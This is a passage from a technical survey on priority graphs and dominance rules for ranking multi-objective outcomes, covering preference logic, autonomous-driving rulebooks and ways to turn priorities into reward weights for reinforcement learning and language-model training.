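Suppose x ⪰ y under the graph. In any linear extension, let k be the first component on which x and y differ. Every component above k in the graph also comes before k in the linear extension, so x and y are equal on all of them. If x were worse on k, nothing above k could make up for it, which would contradict x ⪰ y. So x is better on k and ranks above y in this linear extension.

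To go from the chains to the graph, suppose x ⪰ y fails under the graph. Then x is worse than y on some component i and not better on any component above i. We can list all the components above i, then i, then the rest, following the arrows within each group. This list is a linear extension, because anything above a member of the first group is also above i and so belongs to the first group. The first difference between x and y in the list comes at i or earlier, and x is worse there. So this linear extension ranks y above x, and x ⪰ y doesn't hold under every chain.

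In the obstacle example, the diamond has two linear extensions. From best to worst, one ranks the trajectories c, d, b, a and the other ranks them b, c, d, a. Both rank c above d and a last. They differ only in how they rank b relative to c and d, and these are exactly the pairs that the diamond leaves unranked. A graph with four components and no arrows has 24 linear extensions, and Pareto dominance consists of the pairwise rankings that all 24 share.

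Under a partial order of priorities, outcome x is strictly better than outcome y when x would win under every linear extension, meaning every consistent way of ranking the pairs the designer left unranked. A total order has only one linear extension, itself, so this rule generalises the ranking under a total order.

The result holds for pairs of outcomes but doesn't carry over to the set of non-dominated options. Suppose the car has a fifth trajectory, e, which goes slightly over the line, leaves half the required clearance, and scores (0, −0.5, −0.5, −2.5). It beats b on clearance but loses to it on lane keeping, and it beats c on lane keeping but loses to it on clearance. So e is non-dominated under the diamond, but one chain selects b and the other selects c. A designer who tried every chain and collected the winners would miss the compromise, e. The same method would miss the mining company's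 third site, which has some of both minerals.

Going through the chains is also a poor way to compute the ranking, because 15 components with no arrows between them have about 1.3 trillion linear extensions. Applying the dominance rule directly to two outcomes takes at most 210 checks for any graph with 15 components, one for each ordered pair of components.

### Earlier versions in logic

The dominance rule predates rulebooks and grew out of research on default reasoning, in which a reasoner assumes things like "birds fly" until something more reliable contradicts them. Ryan (1993), in *Prioritising Preference Relations*, asked which elements of a set are best, given several preference relations and a partial order of priority among them. Ryan compared the elements by a generalised lexicographic ordering and found conditions under which best elements exist. There may be no best element when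 there are infinitely many options. For example, if a car's progress can get arbitrarily close to 100 metres but never reach it, every outcome may have a better one.

Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens developed the theory further in *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations* (2002). They combine relations instead of numbers, so a component may leave some outcomes unranked. Girard restates their rule in *Modal logic for belief and preference change* (2008). Overall, x is at least as good as y exactly when, for every component, x is either at least as good as y on that component or strictly better than y on some higher one. If a component leaves x and y incomparable, x must be strictly better on some higher component, just as if x were worse on this one. When the components are numbers, this is the same as the rule in Censi and colleagues' paper. Their paper cites none of this literature,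 so they may have found the rule independently.

Andréka and colleagues show that two operations are enough to express any finite priority graph. One, which they call "but", puts one relation above another, written A/B when A has priority. The other, "on the other hand", puts two relations side by side, written A ‖ B. The diamond is r1/(r2 ‖ r3)/r4. They also give a short list of equations from which every other valid equation follows. Two of them are:

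- A/(B ‖ C) = (A/B) ‖ (A/C). Putting safety above comfort and progress together is the same as putting it above each of them separately and combining the results.
- (A/B) ‖ B = A ‖ B. If progress also appears on its own, with nothing above it, then ranking safety above a second copy of progress changes nothing.

In preference logic, the formal study of reasoning about what is better, priority graphs represent the reasons behind a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) gives the example of Alice, a house buyer who ranks cost above quality and quality above neighbourhood. Given two affordable houses of poor quality, she chooses the one in the better neighbourhood. With a partial order, she could leave quality and neighbourhood unranked relative to each other. A good house in a bad area would then be incomparable with an equally affordable bad house in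 a good area.

*Normal Forms for Priority Graphs* (van Benthem and Grossi, 2011) deals with yes-or-no properties like these. Without arrows, its version of the rule reduces to set inclusion, so one option ranks at or above another if it has every property the other has. The paper also gives a shortcut for "strictly better", which requires a single gain that lies above all the losses. The shortcut works for chains but not for every partial order. Suppose the only arrows are safety → comfort and legality → progress. A safe, legal trip that is slow and bumpy is then strictly better than a fast, smooth one that is neither safe nor legal, although neither safety nor legality lies above both comfort and progress.

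*Priority Structures in Deontic Logic* (2014) applies priority structures to obligations, including those that arise only when someone has already broken another obligation. An example would be a duty to crash as slowly as possible when a crash is unavoidable.

### Priorities in database search

A skyline query returns every record that no other record Pareto-dominates. Mindolin and Chomicki add priorities among the attributes and call the result a p-skyline. In their example, Mary is choosing among five cars. She prefers BMW to Ford and Ford to Kia, and would like the car to be cheap and new.

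| Car | Price | Year | In the skyline | With year above make and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 30,000 | 2007 | yes | no |
| BMW | 45,000 | 2008 | yes | yes |
| Kia | 20,000 | 2007 | yes | no |
| Ford | 40,000 | 2008 | yes | yes |
| BMW | 50,000 | 2006 | no | no |

The skyline excludes only the older BMW, which is worse than the newer one on both price and year. Once Mary puts year above the other two attributes, only the two 2008 cars remain. Neither ranks above the other, because one is the better make and the other is cheaper.

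Mindolin and Chomicki build their priorities from the same two operations as Andréka and colleagues, but each attribute may appear only once in the formula. They rely on the resulting structure when they infer priorities from examples of what a person likes. The cost is that some partial orders are out of reach. Suppose a designer puts safety above comfort and progress, puts the speed limit above progress, and ranks nothing else. This is a perfectly natural set of priorities, but no formula that uses each component once can express it. A formula that uses safety twice can:

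((speed limit ‖ safety)/progress) ‖ (safety/comfort)

Of the 219 partial orders over four components, 24 have this shape, so p-skylines can express the other 195.

### Is it the only reasonable rule?

Andréka and colleagues also prove that the generalised lexicographic rule is the only way of combining preference relations that meets certain natural conditions. These resemble the conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed for voting, with components in place of voters. Arrow's conditions include that if every voter prefers x to y, the group does too, that the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the voters rank those two, and that no voter is a dictator. With at least three options and complete rankings, only a dictatorship meets all the other conditions. In a chain, the top component is a dictator in Arrow's sense, because any difference on it decides the overall ranking.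 If the overall ranking may leave some pairs of options unranked, other arrangements become possible, such as two top components with neither ranked above the other.

*Priority Product Update as Social Choice* (2007) works through a small case, with two relations and five conditions:

- **Permutation invariance:** Relabelling the outcomes makes no difference to how the method treats them.
- **Locality:** The combined ranking of x and y depends only on how the two relations rank x and y.
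- **Abstentions:** If one relation ties x and y, the other decides.
- **Closed agenda:** The combined result always matches at least one of the two relations.
- **Overruling:** If one relation prevails in one disagreement, it prevails in all of them.

For any pair x and y, each relation can rank x higher, rank y higher, tie them, or leave them incomparable. The first two conditions reduce the method to a table with 4 × 4 = 16 entries. Closed agenda settles the four entries where the relations agree, and abstentions settle the six where exactly one has a tie. In the remaining six, the relations disagree and neither has a tie. When one ranks x higher and the other ranks y higher, closed agenda requires one of them to prevail, and overruling then lets that same relation determine all six entries. The result is the dominance rule for a chain of two components.

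Placing the relations side by side violates closed agenda, because a clash between them produces a gap that neither relation had. The note therefore replaces closed agenda with unanimity and alignment. Unanimity requires the combined result to match the relations whenever they agree. Alignment requires the result to stay the same if one relation moves closer to it. The only two kinds of method that then meet the conditions are putting one relation above the other and putting them side by side, which are the operations Andréka and colleagues use to build every priority graph.

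How much this supports the dominance rule depends on how reasonable the conditions are. Overruling nearly assumes the hierarchy it is meant to justify, and the note acknowledges that it goes against the spirit of democracy. Locality is also a strong requirement. The tolerance filter that Skalse and colleagues use for lexicographic learning violates it, because removing a third option can reverse the choice between the other two.

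Working with relations also discards the sizes of gains and losses before any of the conditions apply. A designer cannot express a willingness to give up a centimetre of clearance to save an hour, though nothing in the theorem implies that such a trade is unreasonable. The Pr-MOMDP, a later reinforcement learning model that also starts from a preorder over rewards, uses a different rule from dominance.

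## Building and refining a priority graph

The dominance rule takes a priority graph as given, so someone must first decide which pairs of components to rank, tie or leave unranked. For example, *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) ranks avoiding collisions above using the turn signals correctly, ties staying on the drivable area with respecting the direction of the lane, and leaves the safety of property and the safety of animals incomparable.

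The components also need careful design, because priorities matter most when the car can't satisfy every rule. Censi and colleagues advise designers to work out what the car should do when it has to break a rule. If a speed-limit component is 0 for compliance and −1 for any breach, a car that is already over the limit loses nothing more by staying over it. A penalty for the time spent above the limit keeps growing until the car slows to the limit. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes.

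### Layers, levels and chains

Some standard graph shapes save the designer from judging every pair separately. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) uses one called TORQ (total order over equivalence classes). The designer sorts the rules into classes and ranks the classes by importance. Rules in the same class tie, so no pair is left unranked. The paper's control method needs this ranking. It first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If there isn't one, it lets the car break the rules in the least important class, then tries other combinations of classes, leaving the most important class until last.

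Lai, Fiaschi and Cococcioni (2020), in *Solving Mixed Pareto-Lexicographic Multi-Objective Optimization Problems*, study parallel chains of objectives, in which each objective has at most one directly above it and one directly below. In a second paper with the same main title, Lai, Fiaschi and colleagues study priority levels, where every objective in a higher level ranks above every objective in a lower one. Pareto dominance applies among objectives in the same level. The diamond has three such levels.

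| Shape | Example with four components | Tied pairs | Unranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | r1 above r2 above r3 above r4 | none | none |
| TORQ layers | r1 above r2 and r3, both above r4 | r2 and r3 | none |
| Diamond (priority levels) | r1 above r2 and r3, both above r4 | none | r2 and r3 |
| Parallel chains | r1 above r2; separately, r3 above r4 | none | the other four |

Parallel chains leave many outcomes incomparable. Suppose safety is above comfort in one chain and legality is above progress in the other. If two trips are equally legal and comfortable, but one has a crash and the other has no crash but takes a minute longer, the graph ranks neither above the other. This is because safety has priority only over the rewards below it in its own chain, and progress is in the other chain.

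Layers and levels have the opposite fault of adding rankings the designer did not choose. Suppose a designer ranks risk above progress and has no opinion about comfort. Putting comfort on the same level as risk ranks it above progress, and putting it on the same level as progress ranks it below risk. Giving comfort its own level ranks it against both. A general graph can leave comfort unconnected.

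The graph's shape also doesn't determine which objective goes at which level. Lai and colleagues give the example of designing a car for low mass, high acceleration, and little intrusion into the footwell in a crash. A maker of fast cars might put mass and acceleration in the top level, while another firm might put mass and intrusion there.

### What a designer can do with a tie

Lai and colleagues describe the objectives within a level as equally important, but formally define them as incomparable in importance. The dominance rule ranks outcomes the same way in either case, but the distinction matters when a designer refines the graph. A related confusion can ruin the comparison of outcomes, as Lai and colleagues show with three options, each with two objectives in the top level and two in the lower one. The numbers below are their costs, negated so that larger is better.

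| Option | Top level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −5 | −2, −2 |
| B | −4, −3 | −7, −6 |
| C | −1, −4 | −9, −8 |

Going down the levels until one option Pareto-dominates the other can produce a cycle, because this rule treats a conflict in the top level as a tie. Here, A and B conflict in the top level, so the lower level decides, and A wins. B beats C in the same way, but C beats A in the top level. Under the dominance rule, C still beats A, but B is incomparable with both, because no gain in the lower level can make up for a loss in the top one.

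Lai and colleagues' formal definition avoids the circle by filtering. The top level removes A, and the lower level then picks B over C. But the definition has the same defect as lexicographic filtering with a tolerance, because removing C would switch the choice from B to A, even though C was not chosen.

A designer can merge tied components into one score. Left and right clearance are natural candidates for merging because *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, treats them as equally important in most driving. Censi and colleagues require the merged score to improve whenever one component improves and the other stays the same. A weighted sum with positive weights meets this requirement.

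Merging tied components brings back the problem of choosing weights, although only among those components. In one of their experiments, a stationary vehicle prevented the research car from changing lanes at a proper distance from an intersection. They tied a penalty for changing lanes too close to the intersection with a penalty for turning away from the lane's direction, then added the two, multiplying the second by a constant. Changing the constant changed the planned path. Wongpiromsarn and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) both describe a weighted sum as the case in which all rules have equal rank. This is true only after somebody has merged the rules, because the dominance rule otherwise applies Pareto dominance to tied components.

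TORQ does not meet the requirement, because it scores each class by its worst violation. Suppose lane keeping and the speed limit tie, and both rank above comfort. Two trajectories follow the same path and cross the line by the same amount, so each has a lane-keeping violation of 0.4. The first brakes for the speed limit, so its speed violation is 0.1 and its comfort violation is 0.2. The second has a speed violation of 0.3 and a comfort violation of 0.1. The worst violation in the upper class is 0.4 for both, so TORQ compares them on comfort and ranks the second higher. The dominance rule would rank the first higher, because it does better on speed and no worse on lane keeping. Xiao and colleagues consider equal scores very unlikely in practice, but two trajectories on the same path could easily have them.

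Incomparable components are not ready for merging. The designer first has to decide whether one ranks above the other or the two tie.

### Changes that keep earlier rankings

Censi and colleagues want to let several parties work on the same graph. A regulator could publish a basic rulebook, and each country and manufacturer could add to it. This works only if later additions don't undo the regulator's decisions. Censi and colleagues prove that three operations are safe, meaning that if outcome x was strictly better than outcome y before the change, it still is afterwards.

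- **Adding an arrow.** This only adds ways to make up for a loss, provided that the new arrow doesn't turn an existing strict ranking into a tie.
- **Merging tied components.** Suppose x was strictly better than y partly because of a gain on one of two tied components, and the merged score doesn't show a gain. Then x must be worse on the other component. Since x was better overall, it has a gain above that loss, and this gain is also above everything that the merged score is above.
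- **Adding a component at the bottom.** If x was strictly better than y, it has a gain somewhere. The new component lies below that gain, so a loss on it can't matter.

The third operation can separate outcomes that used to tie, but it never reverses a strict ranking.

At nuTonomy, the self-driving car company where Censi and colleagues worked, developers kept refining the rulebook until they had a total order, which the planner then used.

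Adding a component anywhere else is riskier. Suppose two roads lead past a farm, one 2 km long and the other 3 km. They tie on every component except length, so the shorter road is better. The designer then adds a rule against scaring farm animals, on which the shorter road scores −1 and the longer road 0.

| Position of the new rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Below length | The short road is still better |
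| Unranked against length | The roads are incomparable |
| Tied with length, then merged | The weights decide |
| Above length | The long road is better |

When someone discovers a safety problem late, the rule that addresses it usually belongs near the top of the priority graph. This is awkward because, after adding the rule there, the designer can't rely on any earlier comparison between outcomes that differ on it.

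### Splitting the collision rule

The theorem doesn't cover splitting one component into two, which is the reverse of merging. Censi and colleagues showed how much such a split can change. They added two vehicles to their planner's picture of the road, about 12 metres ahead of the car, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving towards it at 1.0 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². It needed 9.5² / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 12.9 metres to stop, so it would hit something even if the other vehicles stood still.

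Censi and colleagues considered a car facing a vehicle that was driving the wrong way in its lane. They first used one rule for all collisions, with the car's expected speed at impact as the penalty. The planner swerved into the opposite lane, since the longer path left more distance for braking. They then split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding collisions caused by a third party. The planner now kept the car in its lane, where it would hit the other vehicle at a higher speed but would not be to blame.

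The two versions are different refinements of the same graph. Each outcome can be written as a pair, with at-fault collisions first. If the impact speed is 3 m/s after swerving and 4 m/s after staying in lane, swerving is (−3, 0) and staying is (0, −4). These outcomes are incomparable when neither component has priority. Adding the components makes swerving better, because −3 is greater than −4. Ranking the at-fault component higher makes staying better. The theorem allows both changes because the original graph did not rank the two components.

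Deciding whether a car should accept a harder crash to avoid being at fault takes more than technical judgment. Censi and colleagues argue that national and global regulations, written after public debate, should set such priorities about safety and liability, rather than engineers.

### How many rules

As of 2019, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for cars that drove themselves within a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, arranged in about a dozen ordered groups. Human safety would be at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom, with most of the order in between open to debate. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules in priority levels, though at least two of the rules are placeholders that no trajectory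 can violate.

Grouping rules leaves fewer pairs to compare. There are 19,900 pairs among 200 rules, but only 66 among 12 groups. *ScenicRules* orders groups of rules and gives each group its own small rulebook. However, ranking one group above another ranks every rule in the first above every rule in the second, including pairs that nobody has looked at.

### What an arrow cannot express

An arrow is absolute, in that any gain on the higher component outweighs any loss on the lower one. Suppose a designer thinks that an extra metre of clearance is worth a minute's delay but that an extra centimetre isn't worth an hour. Three graphs are available for clearance and progress if the two don't tie:

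- With clearance above progress, the car accepts both delays.
- With progress above clearance, it accepts neither.
- With no arrow, both choices are left undecided, including the easy one about the metre.

A tie also leaves both cases undecided, unless the designer merges the components and sets an exchange rate between them. No graph can separate the two cases, because the dominance rule ignores the sizes of gains and losses. Leaving out an arrow helps a designer who doesn't know which component matters more, but not one who knows that clearance matters more up to a point.

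Wray and colleagues make the same complaint about lexicographic orders, which rule out taking a minimal risk for a large saving in cost. Xiao and colleagues had the same problem when they used TORQ to test recorded driving. Their test fails a trajectory whenever the computer finds a better one, even if the improvement is tiny. They suggest adding a "provisional pass" for such cases.

One remedy is to change the component and keep the arrow. Wongpiromsarn counts only the amount by which a risk exceeds a threshold, so all trajectories below the threshold tie and less important rules can decide between them. The threshold works like the cap on the ass's food and keeps the comparison free of cycles. With a threshold at one metre of clearance, the car no longer gives up an hour to increase its clearance from 1.20 to 1.21 metres, but it would still do so to go from 0.98 to 0.99 metres.

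Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues instead loosen the comparison with a relative tolerance ε. They compare violations, where smaller is better. An outcome x passes the test against y if, for each rule, either x's violation is at most (1 + ε) times y's, or x's violation of some more important rule is less than (1 + ε) times y's. The second condition can let through much worse outcomes. With ε = 0.1 and the more important rule listed first, an outcome with violations (1.05, 100) passes against (1, 1). It is worse on both rules, but because 1.05 is less than 1.1 on the first, it passes however large its violation of the second. This would be a poor description of what anyone wants from a car, but the definition is meant to speed up a search, where it cut computing time by up to two orders of magnitude. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues note that the solutions it accepts need not be near-optimal.

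### Priorities that depend on the situation

A fixed graph also has the same priorities everywhere, while a designer may want different ones for a motorway and a school street. Wray and colleagues' 2015 model allows this by dividing the states into parts, each with its own order of objectives. Their semi-autonomous car puts saving time first when the driver is attentive and sparing the driver effort first when the driver is tired. They used road maps from ten cities and let the car drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. On the map of Boston, the planner chose a more direct route for an attentive driver and a longer one, with more self-driving, for a tired driver. They also prove that for some such problems, no fixed set of weights reliably produces the right policy.

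These models choose actions separately in each state, and the choices may conflict. Suppose a car follows different priorities in the city and on the motorway. In the city it heads for the motorway to avoid pedestrians, but once there it turns back because the route through the city is shorter. It goes back and forth and never arrives. The convergence proof of Wray and colleagues needs an extra assumption about how the parts affect one another, and Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) point out in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* that the model doesn't guarantee a policy free of such loops.

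Their own model ranks the contexts as well as the objectives. A stretch of road that counts as both a city street and a construction zone follows the priorities of whichever context ranks higher. The planner works in three steps:

1. It computes a policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere, then combines them by using each state's own context.
2. It checks whether the car can reach the goal from every state.
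3. If it can't, the planner recomputes the policies of the lowest-ranked contexts involved, keeping the others fixed, and includes higher-ranked ones only if the problem remains.

Rustagi and colleagues show that this finds a policy without dead ends whenever one exists. The order within each context is still total, so the designer has to rank every pair of objectives in each context.

*Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024) assumes that traffic rules normally don't conflict, and its agent uses a rulebook only in situations where an exception to a rule may be justified. The reward then gives less weight to the rule that another overrides.

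A designer can also keep the graph fixed and define components that depend on the situation. The split collision rule does this by counting an impact under one component or the other, depending on who is at fault. Comfort could likewise become two components, one for motorways and one for school streets, each with its own place in the graph. The dominance rule can then still compare whole trips, but every distinction adds components that the designer has to place.

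## Turning a priority graph into weights

The quickest way to train an agent with a priority graph is to derive weights from the graph and have a standard algorithm maximise the weighted sum of the rewards. *From STL Rulebooks to Rewards* (Aguilar et al., 2021) proposed an early method of this kind, which builds a reward from a partially ordered set of rules.

### Weights for the diamond

Suppose each reward in the diamond is a whole number from 0 to 9. A component's weight must exceed the most that everything below it could lose, so we can work upwards from the bottom:

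weight = 1 + 9 × (sum of the weights of all components below)

- r4 has nothing below it, so its weight is 1.
- r2 and r3 each get 1 + 9 × 1 = 10.
- r1 gets 1 + 9 × (10 + 10 + 1) = 190.

The weights work if the smallest gain on a reward outweighs the largest possible losses on all the rewards below it combined. A one-point gain on r2 adds 10 to the weighted sum, while losses on r4 subtract at most 9. A one-point gain on r1 adds 190, while losses on the other three subtract at most 90 + 90 + 9 = 189. So if the dominance rule ranks x strictly above y, x also has the larger weighted sum. This works for any graph without ties, because every reward on which x loses is below a topmost reward on which x gains, and each of those gains outweighs all the losses below it.

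For the chain, the formula gives weights of 1000, 100, 10 and 1. The rewards then become the digits of the weighted sum, so (5, 6, 2, 0) scores 5,620. Comparing these sums is the same as comparing the reward vectors lexicographically.

### An exchange rate nobody chose

Turning the diamond into weights loses the incomparability between r2 and r3. The diamond leaves (5, 6, 2, 0) and (5, 3, 4, 0) incomparable, because the first is better on r2 and the second on r3. Their weighted sums are 1,030 and 1,020, so the agent prefers the first. It trades r2 against r3 one for one, as if the designer had declared them tied and merged them with equal weights.

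Weights of 280, 10, 20 and 1 preserve the arrows just as well, but under them the second outcome wins by 1,510 to 1,500. Weighting can also let the bottom component settle a conflict between higher ones, which never happens under the dominance rule. Under the original weights, for example, (5, 4, 4, 1) beats (5, 6, 2, 0) only because it has one more point of r4.

If all the weights are positive, the option with the largest weighted sum is always non-dominated. But some non-dominated options, like the mining company's third site, don't have the largest sum under any positive weights.

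### Why the guarantee fails for expected returns

The check works only if every gain is at least one point, but expected returns can improve by arbitrarily small amounts. Improving r1 by 0.01 adds 1.9 to the sum, so a two-point loss on r4 outweighs it, and losses on the rewards below r1 can reach 189.

A policy that randomizes between actions can make the gain arbitrarily small. Suppose three actions yield (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 9). A policy that takes the first with probability p and otherwise the second has expected reward (p, 0, 0, 0). Under the diamond, this beats the third action for every p above 0. But the policy's weighted sum is 190p and the third action's is 9, so the weights favour the third action whenever p is below 9/190, or about 0.047. A weight of 19,000 on r1 would lower that threshold to 0.00047, but no finite weight lowers it to zero. This is the same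 impossibility result as for lexicographic orders. Small gains can also arise from chance in the environment, without deliberate mixing. For example, two manoeuvres may differ by one in a thousand in their risk of a crash.

Discounting can make the weighted sum favor r2 over r1 even when nothing is random. At γ = 0.9, a point of r1 earned 20 steps from now is worth 0.12 today, or 23 after weighting. Losing one point of r2 on each of the first three steps lowers the weighted return by 27, so an agent maximizing that return would give up the point of r1 to avoid those losses.

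In a finite problem, weights that fall steeply enough from each priority to the next still pick out a best policy for a chain, because the agent only needs to consider finitely many deterministic policies. How steeply the weights must fall depends on the gaps between those policies' values, which the designer doesn't know before training.

This problem occurs in language-model training. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems correctly and for keeping its answers under 4,000 tokens (fragments of words). They wanted correctness to come first, so they kept its weight at 1 and lowered the length weight in steps from 1 to 0.25. At 0.5, a correct long answer scores 1 and a wrong short one scores 0.5, so the weights pass the check for single outcomes. But lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the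 limit.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn. The averages are consistent with that explanation. With equal weights and a standard algorithm, the share of overlong answers on one set of competition problems fell from 85.6 to 2.1 per cent, while accuracy fell from 55.4 to 50.2 per cent. That change increases the weighted sum whenever the length weight is more than about 0.06 (5.2/83.5) times the accuracy weight.

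With the paper's own training algorithm, giving the length reward only for correct answers raised accuracy on the same problems from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent. It also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

### Making the weights steeper

Weights are safer in motion planning, where the planner compares definite trajectories instead of expected returns. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a total order of rules that a trajectory either passes or fails. Each rule's weight is 2.01 times that of the rule below it, so three rules get about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01, and passing one rule outweighs passing all the rules below it. If two trajectories pass the same rules, the planner prefers the one with the higher average degree of compliance. This method needs two optimisation stages, whereas checking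 every combination of N rules could take 2ᴺ. The planner can replan 7 to 10 times a second.

With that average, a large improvement on a minor rule can outweigh a small one on a major rule when two trajectories fail the same rules, as Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli (2024) point out in *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*. They also tested a car that had finished overtaking and was still in the oncoming lane. Under the pass-or-fail reward it stayed there, because moving back broke one more rule, the one about keeping to the centre of the lane.

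Their own cost function uses the degrees of violation directly:

cost = λᴺr₀ + λᴺ⁻¹r₁ + … + λrₙ₋₁ (with n = N)

Here r₀ is the violation of the most important of N rules. At small λ, a minor breach of the safety distance can be penalised as much as a minor departure from the lane centre. The algorithm raises λ as it searches, so that the more important rules increasingly outweigh the less important ones. For any two trajectories, a large enough λ produces the lexicographic order, but no single λ works for every pair when violations vary continuously.

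Penlington and colleagues tried this with five rules in a few simulated scenes. When a pedestrian stepped out too close for a car travelling at 50 km/h to stop, the car went around through the opposite lane. At 18 km/h, it stopped in its own lane. These tests demonstrate planning with a total order, but they used no learning agent and produced no collision rates.

They argue that because computers have finite precision, a scalar that represents the order exists in practice. That scalar may not fit in a standard number format, because one 64-bit number has too few values to distinguish every pair of 64-bit numbers. A learning agent meets a limit much earlier, because the large weight that protects r1 also magnifies errors in its estimated value, which makes r4 hard to learn. With a weight of 190, an error of 0.05 in the estimated value of r1 shifts the sum by 9.5, which is more than the whole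 range of r4 in a single step.

### Two driving rewards

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, drew a driving reward as a directed graph and weighted it by level. The top level contains the events that end a run (a collision, leaving the road or reaching the goal). Traffic rules come next, followed by progress and risk side by side, then driving style (speed and lane position), then comfort. The objectives have similar scales. The events at the top get a weight of 50, while traffic rules, progress and risk get 1. Each level after progress and risk has a quarter of the weight of the one before, so driving style gets 0.25 and comfort 0.0625.

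Higher levels tend to count for more under these weights, but the weights don't guarantee the priorities in the graph. A step that breaks a traffic rule loses 1, but it can gain up to 1 on progress and another 1 on risk, so the gains can outweigh the penalty.

The paper was partly a response to a failure in which a car stuck behind an obstacle eventually drives into it, because the penalties for waiting add up. Whether the paper's own weights prevent this depends on the discount factor. A stationary car gets a penalty of 0.125 per step for being below the desired speed, and a collision at crawling speed carries a penalty of 25. Leaving risk penalties aside, 200 undiscounted steps of waiting add up to the same penalty as the collision. At γ = 0.99, the total penalty for waiting forever is only 12.5, so the car does better to wait.

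Abouelazm and colleagues also gave progress a higher priority than rulebooks usually do, because an agent with too little weight on progress may learn to stand still. Their choice of priorities therefore depended partly on the weighted sum meant to implement them.

Experiments at simulated junctions without traffic lights compared the reward with versions that left out some of the objectives. Each cell gives two percentages of runs, the first for the lightest traffic and the second for the densest.

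| Reward used in training | Success | Collision | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules and progress | 34.2 / 21.2 | 42.5 / 61.9 | 23.2 / 16.7 |
| The same plus driving style and comfort | 64.0 / 36.3 | 35.5 / 62.7 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| The same plus risk | 73.1 / 48.4 | 19.6 / 38.8 | 7.3 / 12.8 |

Adding the risk objective clearly reduces collisions, but it also sent more cars off the road, even though staying on the road is at the top of the graph. All three versions weight by level, so the experiment can't show whether that is any better than other weights.

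*Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* multiplies coefficients down the graph. Near an obstacle, avoiding collisions has a coefficient of 1, and staying in the lane and staying on the road each have 0.1. Elsewhere, every coefficient is 1. Crossing a solid line to get past a blocked lane therefore incurs a tenth of the usual penalty.

The researchers built 1,000 simulated scenarios with a blocked lane and used 800 for training. Agents that controlled the steering and acceleration directly could not learn the task, and the rulebook reward made no clear difference to them. An agent that chose whole trajectories learned the task and did better with the rulebook reward. It mostly failed by returning to its lane too early. The benefit may come from the smaller lane penalty near obstacles rather than the ranking of the rules, since no experiment separated the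 two. The agent relied on the simulator to detect the obstacles.

### Combining objectives without a sum

A weighted sum lets a high value on one objective pay for a value near zero on another. In 2025, El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, proposed combining objectives with a power mean instead. They rescale each expected return to a "fulfilment" between 0 and 1 and compute

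M = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p move it towards the smallest entry, passing through the geometric mean at p = 0, and the logic's "and" uses p ≤ 0. With two objectives and p = −2, a combined score of 0.5 guarantees that neither is below 0.38, while an average of 0.5 allows one of them to be 0. (The paper gives 0.38 as the guarantee for a score of 0.9, but its formula yields 0.82.)

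An offset δ gives a less important objective lower priority by replacing its value v with (v + δ)/(1 + δ). Suppose comfort is at 0.2 with an offset of 0.5, and safety has no offset. Under the geometric mean, a small improvement in safety is worth more than the same improvement in comfort until safety reaches 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Beyond that point comfort is worth more, and the agent may give up some safety for it. Priority therefore shifts gradually, which is a much weaker constraint than an arrow in a priority graph. Because offsets are numbers, they rank or tie any two objectives in the same list and can't leave a pair unranked.

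The method learned quickly. In a simulated moon landing, it reached the target score after 20,000 steps, compared with 36,000 for CrossQ, a recent algorithm designed to learn from few steps, and 128,000 for DDPG, which the method extends. On a one-legged hopping robot, it averaged 2,289 points after 48,000 steps, compared with 750 without the logic. Many of the robots trained without the logic stood still, which earned about 1,000 points. The formula for the hopping robot contains no offsets, so that comparison supports the power mean but provides little evidence about priorities. El Mabsout and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm's performance after long training is lower.

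### Keeping a standard algorithm

The main argument for weights is that developers can keep their existing training code and add a new objective as one more term. When outcomes are certain and take few values, the weights can also preserve every arrow in the priority graph. However, weights introduce hidden exchange rates between rewards, and once the agent works with expectations, they no longer guarantee that every arrow is preserved.

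*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao et al., 2026) keeps the standard algorithms and changes how they combine the signals. Language-model training typically scores each answer by its advantage, or how much better or worse it did than expected. If a primary advantage A and a secondary advantage B have opposite signs, the sum A + αB takes the sign of B whenever α|B| is larger than |A|. A smaller α makes this rarer but can't prevent it. The paper's method instead multiplies A by 1 − tanh(α|B|/|A|) (omitting a tiny constant). This factor is always positive, so a conflict can weaken the primary signal but can't reverse it.

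They trained a model with correctness as the primary objective and length as the secondary one, and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Standard algorithm | Before training | Added signals | New combination |
|---|---|---|---|
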